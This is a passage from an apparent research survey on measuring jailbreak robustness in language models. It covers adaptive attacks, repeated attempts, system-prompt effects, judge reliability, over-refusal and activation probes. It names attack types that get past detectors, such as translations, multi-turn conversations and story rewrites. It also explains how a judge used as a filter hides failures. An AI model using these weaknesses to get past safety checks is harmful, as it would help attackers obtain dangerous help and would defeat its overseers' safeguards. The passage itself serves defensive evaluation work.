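Two jailbreaks may have similar descriptions but work differently inside the model. Jailbreaks with no obvious tactic in common may also work in similar ways. In the experiments of Ball and colleagues, a vector derived from gibberish suffixes stopped readable jailbreaks. The dictionary therefore cannot replace measurements of activations, and a good reconstruction does not show that two attacks share an internal cause.

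Kang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, make the related criticism that human-written categories need not match a model's own representations. When they plotted their 1,494 prompts by activation, different families of attack overlapped substantially, which fits the idea of a shared mechanism. However, the plot had only two dimensions, and it took 25 to capture 73% of the variation, so families that overlap in the plot may be separate in other dimensions. A more direct test would be whether jailbreaks have more similar effects on the activations when they share a primitive.

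ASCoT could still work without a shared internal cause, because a model might learn to recognize each tactic separately. Its protection would then depend more on the dictionary being complete, and a dictionary built from papers will miss any kind of tactic that nobody has published. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) took most of its 28 jailbreaks from bug-bounty submissions and expert testers, which suggests that academic papers cover only part of what skilled attackers use. Some tests may have the same gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, draws its attacks from published work, so a model trained on such a dictionary could score well on it and still be vulnerable to unpublished kinds of tactics.

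A company that runs a bug bounty could add the submissions to a private dictionary. It could first examine the submissions that the existing primitives reconstruct worst, since they are the most likely to contain something new.

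## How to tell whether a hardened model is safer

Developers usually test a hardened model by running a fixed list of published attacks on it before and after training. If the success rate falls from 40% to 2%, the model resists those attacks better. But an attacker who finds them blocked will try something else, so developers also need to estimate how well the model resists attacks that are not on the list.

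### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks had broken 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. Most of these defences had kept attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

Fixed lists of prompts make a defence look better than it is, partly because the prompts worked against earlier models and nobody has searched for the new model's weak points. Developers also often use examples of the same attacks for training or choosing settings, so a good result may show only that the defence works on their particular wording. The hardened model in *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, did much better on jailbreaks from its own training pipeline than on those that people had written separately.

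A developer can detect this kind of overfitting by keeping whole families of attack out of training, rather than just some of the prompts, and testing the model on them. Someone also has to attack the finished model with full knowledge of how it works, to find weaknesses that training left behind or created. For HARC, that would mean searching for prompts that suppress both of its signals, which its team did not try.

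Nasr and colleagues recommend testing a defence with both human attackers and automated attacks. In a selection of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, which gave the humans an advantage. The failure of a strong attack does not prove that a defence works, so developers should also report what the attackers knew, how many queries they made and how much computing power they had.

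The choice of attacks matters too. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One attack, an automated search, succeeded on more than 90% of requests with six of the models but on none with OpenAI's o1-mini. A developer who used only that attack would have judged o1-mini secure, but another attack, which hides the request inside a different task, succeeded against it 68.5% of the time.

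Security Cube also measures how consistently an attack works, how well its prompts transfer to other models and how much it costs to run. For defences, it measures added cost, the change in ordinary performance and the relative drop in attack success:

defence success rate = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 40% scores 0.5, and so does one that lowers it from 2% to 1%. Reports should therefore give the remaining success rate alongside the score.

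### Repeated attempts

Most tables report the results of one attempt per attack on each request, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A small test can easily miss a success rate this low. Even if all 100 of a developer's attempts fail, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate there is a 37% chance that all 100 would fail. It takes about 300 attempts to reduce the chance of seeing no successes to 5%.

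Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts at every request, while model B always answers two requests out of 100 and never answers the other 98. With one attempt per request, B looks worse, at 2% to A's 1%. After 100 attempts per request, A has answered about 63 of the requests and B still only two.

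Attempts also affect one another. A person can learn from each refusal and write a prompt that is more likely to succeed, while a company can suspend the account and end the attack. If the software always picks the most probable token, sending the same prompt again should produce the same answer. A useful test therefore reports success after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request, along with what changed between attempts.

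Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 harmful questions and measured how much the outcomes varied. They define this measure as the spread of success rates across different requests, but the values they list for single questions mostly match the spread of the ten outcomes:

β = √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of the ten prompts that succeeded. The nested-task attack had an average β of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5, so a single attempt would be weak evidence of whether it works on a given question. A low value is ambiguous, because β is zero both when an attack always succeeds and when it always fails. An attack that makes random changes to the text had a fairly stable β of 0.16, perhaps because its average success rate across the ten models was only 18%.

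### Conversations and system prompts

Testing single messages cannot show whether someone could get a harmful answer over several messages. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a multi-turn attack succeeded on 53% of requests with o1-mini and 35.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the automated search succeeded on at most 5% with either model. Each message in such a conversation may look harmless, so the judge has to read all the answers together.

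Companies that build products on a model also give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary system prompts change how easily a model can be jailbroken. They used seven open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, three attacks and 50 harmful requests. They prepared each attack against the model's default state, then reused the same text with five system prompts, each giving the model a personality trait such as openness or agreeableness.

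Without an attack, the models gave no harmful answers under any of these prompts. With an attack, at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58% (from 1 to 29 of 50 requests). The same personality raised another attack's success rate by only four percentage points and did not change the third's, so a developer cannot simply draw up a list of safe personalities.

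Everyday roles had similar effects. One attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% when the system prompt made the model a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it made the model a performance engineer. A developer who tested only the default state would miss this variation.

Park and colleagues summarise the variation with a State Sensitivity Indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates across states)

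In the most extreme case, the six success rates were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 and therefore an SSI of 0.60. Under the same attack, Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same SSI, 0.62, but for the opposite reason, since the attack succeeded 90% of the time by default and all five personalities lowered that rate. Vicuna 7B had an excellent SSI of 0.98 because the attack nearly always worked. The success rate in the worst state is more useful to a developer than the SSI, but only if a second set of requests confirms it, since the highest of several measurements tends to be partly luck.

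Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on Llama 2 13B's activations just before it answered, to predict whether an attack would succeed. Across the default state and the five personalities, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.94 with the success rate. Across 15 everyday roles, the correlation was 0.61. The researchers did not alter the activations, so these results do not show that the pattern the classifier detects causes the differences in success rate. The same 50 requests also appeared in every state, so the classifier may partly have learned which requests were easy. A developer could still use it to score hundreds of system prompts with little compute, then run full attacks only on those with the highest predicted success rates.

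### Checking the judge

An attack's measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Xu and colleagues compared several automated judges with human annotators. The success rate differed from the one based on human judgments by 11.7 percentage points when a single model gave a yes-or-no verdict, and by 8.3 points when Llama Guard was the judge. A panel of models that assessed different aspects of the answer came within 0.34 points, but used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard. The judges that disagreed with people often reacted to superficial cues, such as an agreeable opening, or misjudged harmful content in a fictional setting.

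Matching the overall success rate is not enough, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 answers as harmful. A judge also marks 20, but only ten of them are the same. The two success rates are identical, although the judge missed half of the harmful answers. Xu and colleagues therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

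In this example, the judge and the people agree on 80 answers and would agree on 68 by chance alone, so κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Human annotators in the study reached 0.84, and Llama Guard reached 0.80.

A judge can also be too similar to the defence. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defence which uses the judge as its own filter will get a perfect score. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers and the judge flags 90 of them. The filter blocks those 90, and the judge misses the other ten again when it scores the defence. The measured attack success rate is therefore zero, even though ten harmful answers got through.

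The same problem can affect a hardened model if its developers used the judge to select training examples. An attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to score the harmful answer as harmless, which makes the attack look ineffective. Developers can reduce these risks by using a judge that was not used in training and having people check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge scored as harmless.

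### Over-refusal and lost capability

Tests of ordinary ability detect only some over-refusal. Xu and colleagues found that circuit breakers slightly lowered accuracy on logic, mathematics and questions about American football, subjects in which few questions sound dangerous. But in Chen, Wang and colleagues' tests, models with circuit breakers refused many harmless requests that sounded alarming. A test needs both ordinary questions and harmless ones that sound alarming, because a model can lose general ability or refuse more, and either problem can occur without the other.

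Comparisons of hardening methods are fairest when the hardened models have equal rates of over-refusal. If a new method stops more attacks than an old one but makes the model refuse three times as many harmless requests, it may only have made the model more likely to refuse in general. A developer could adjust the strength of both methods until the two models refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare how many attacks succeed. Few published comparisons of hardened models do this.

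### Using internal signals to detect attacks

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use its activations to detect harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how researchers at Google DeepMind built such detectors to find requests for help with cyberattacks. The detectors are probes, which read activations the model has already computed and so add almost no cost. The researchers built them as follows:

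1. Collect prompts and label them as attacks or harmless.
2. Run Gemini 2.5 Flash on each prompt and record the activation of every token in one middle layer.
3. Train a small network to turn these activations into a score for the whole prompt.
4. Choose a threshold on separate prompts, and flag any new prompt that scores above it.

Combining the token scores is difficult. The simplest probe averages them. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, and the user surrounds it with 9,980 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code alone, so the probe would miss the request. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but a long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to contain a high score by chance.

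Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise. They average the probe's scores over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe has learned to treat as important, and use the highest average. With equal weights, a run with one token that scores 5 and nine that score −1 averages only −0.4, while a run of ten harmful tokens that each score 5 averages 5.

They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on changed inputs, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. An attention probe weights tokens by importance across the whole prompt. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompts:

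| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
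| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design almost solved the problem of length without training on any long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Stories remained difficult for every detector in the table. Another model wrote each story prompt in a single attempt, so a persistent attacker might do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

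The researchers chose the thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, so that a million prompts include 100 attacks. A probe that misses 8.6% of attacks would catch about 91 of them. If it also flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts, as this probe did on short ones, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

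A cascade reduces this problem: the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Detectors of this kind need adaptive tests as much as hardened models do. JBShield, a detector based on activations, let no attacks through in some earlier tests, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that it often failed against an attack designed with knowledge of the detector.

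### Detecting attacks or changing the model

Xu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the two approaches. Hidden State Guard blocks a prompt if a model's activations look suspicious, while circuit breakers change the model's weights. The figures show the share of previously successful attacks that each defence stopped on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | Hidden State Guard: Mistral | Hidden State Guard: Llama | Circuit breakers: Mistral | Circuit breakers: Llama |
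|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 96% | 97% | 47% | 76% |
| Request disguised as code | 100% | 100% | 80% | 29% |
| Translation | 20% | 49% | 86% | 78% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 32% | 46% | 63% | 24% |

The detector stopped at least 96% of attacks of each of 11 types and failed badly only on translations and conversations. Circuit breakers were less effective against most attacks but did much better on translations, perhaps because they act on the harmful answer, whatever language the request is in. Nobody adapted these attacks to the detector, so it may stop fewer attacks designed to evade it. Xu and colleagues call for tests with attackers who know how such defences work.

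A detector leaves the model's answers to unflagged prompts unchanged. If a new attack appears, the company can adjust the threshold or retrain the detector within days, and it can also review flagged accounts. These advantages disappear if the company releases the weights, because anyone running the model can then leave out the detector, as they can any correction applied at run time.

Combining training with a detector helps most if they fail on different prompts. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's training and 10% get past the detector. If the failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But if both defences depend on the same harm signal in the prompt, a jailbreak that suppresses this signal gets past both, and the combined figure could be as high as 10%. A developer should measure how often both fail on the same prompt, and could pair a detector that reads the prompt with training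 that acts on the answer.

### Leading models in 2026

Google has deployed probes that use internal signals to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. Anthropic has protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges.

There is less public evidence that developers train leading models with the methods that alter activations. Xu and colleagues studied ten models, the newest from 2025, and list what developers have disclosed about the safety of each. The list includes filtered training data, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, guardrails and training in which the model reasons about safety rules, but not removing a refusal direction, latent adversarial training or circuit breakers. Developers disclosed nothing about the safety of two of the models,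 and the other entries are brief, so companies may use such methods without saying so.

Tests of hosted products cannot establish whether hardening made a model safer, because a product can include filters as well as the model. FAR.AI succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that difference could reflect filters rather than better training. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update hosted models without announcing it, so a result may apply only to the version tested.

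The remaining failures matter more as models improve. Earlier studies had found that a complicated jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse, which would limit the harm an attacker could do with them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that this loss is smaller in more capable models. Anthropic researchers measured accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of biology and other sciences, with and without 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they used the best result from ten ways of asking the question, because a determined attacker would look for the best wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible.

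The strongest attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers evaded them almost every time and barely reduced the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a leading model much less capable. However, multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for dangerous work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

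An attack success rate counts every harmful answer equally, no matter how much it helps an attacker. If two models each give harmful answers to 2% of requests, the more capable one will probably give more useful help. Developers can measure how serious the jailbreaks are by having experts grade the harmful answers, and by checking whether one jailbreak works on many requests or has to be rebuilt for each. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions across a whole subject at full capability is far more serious than one that produces a single vague answer, even if each counts as one success.
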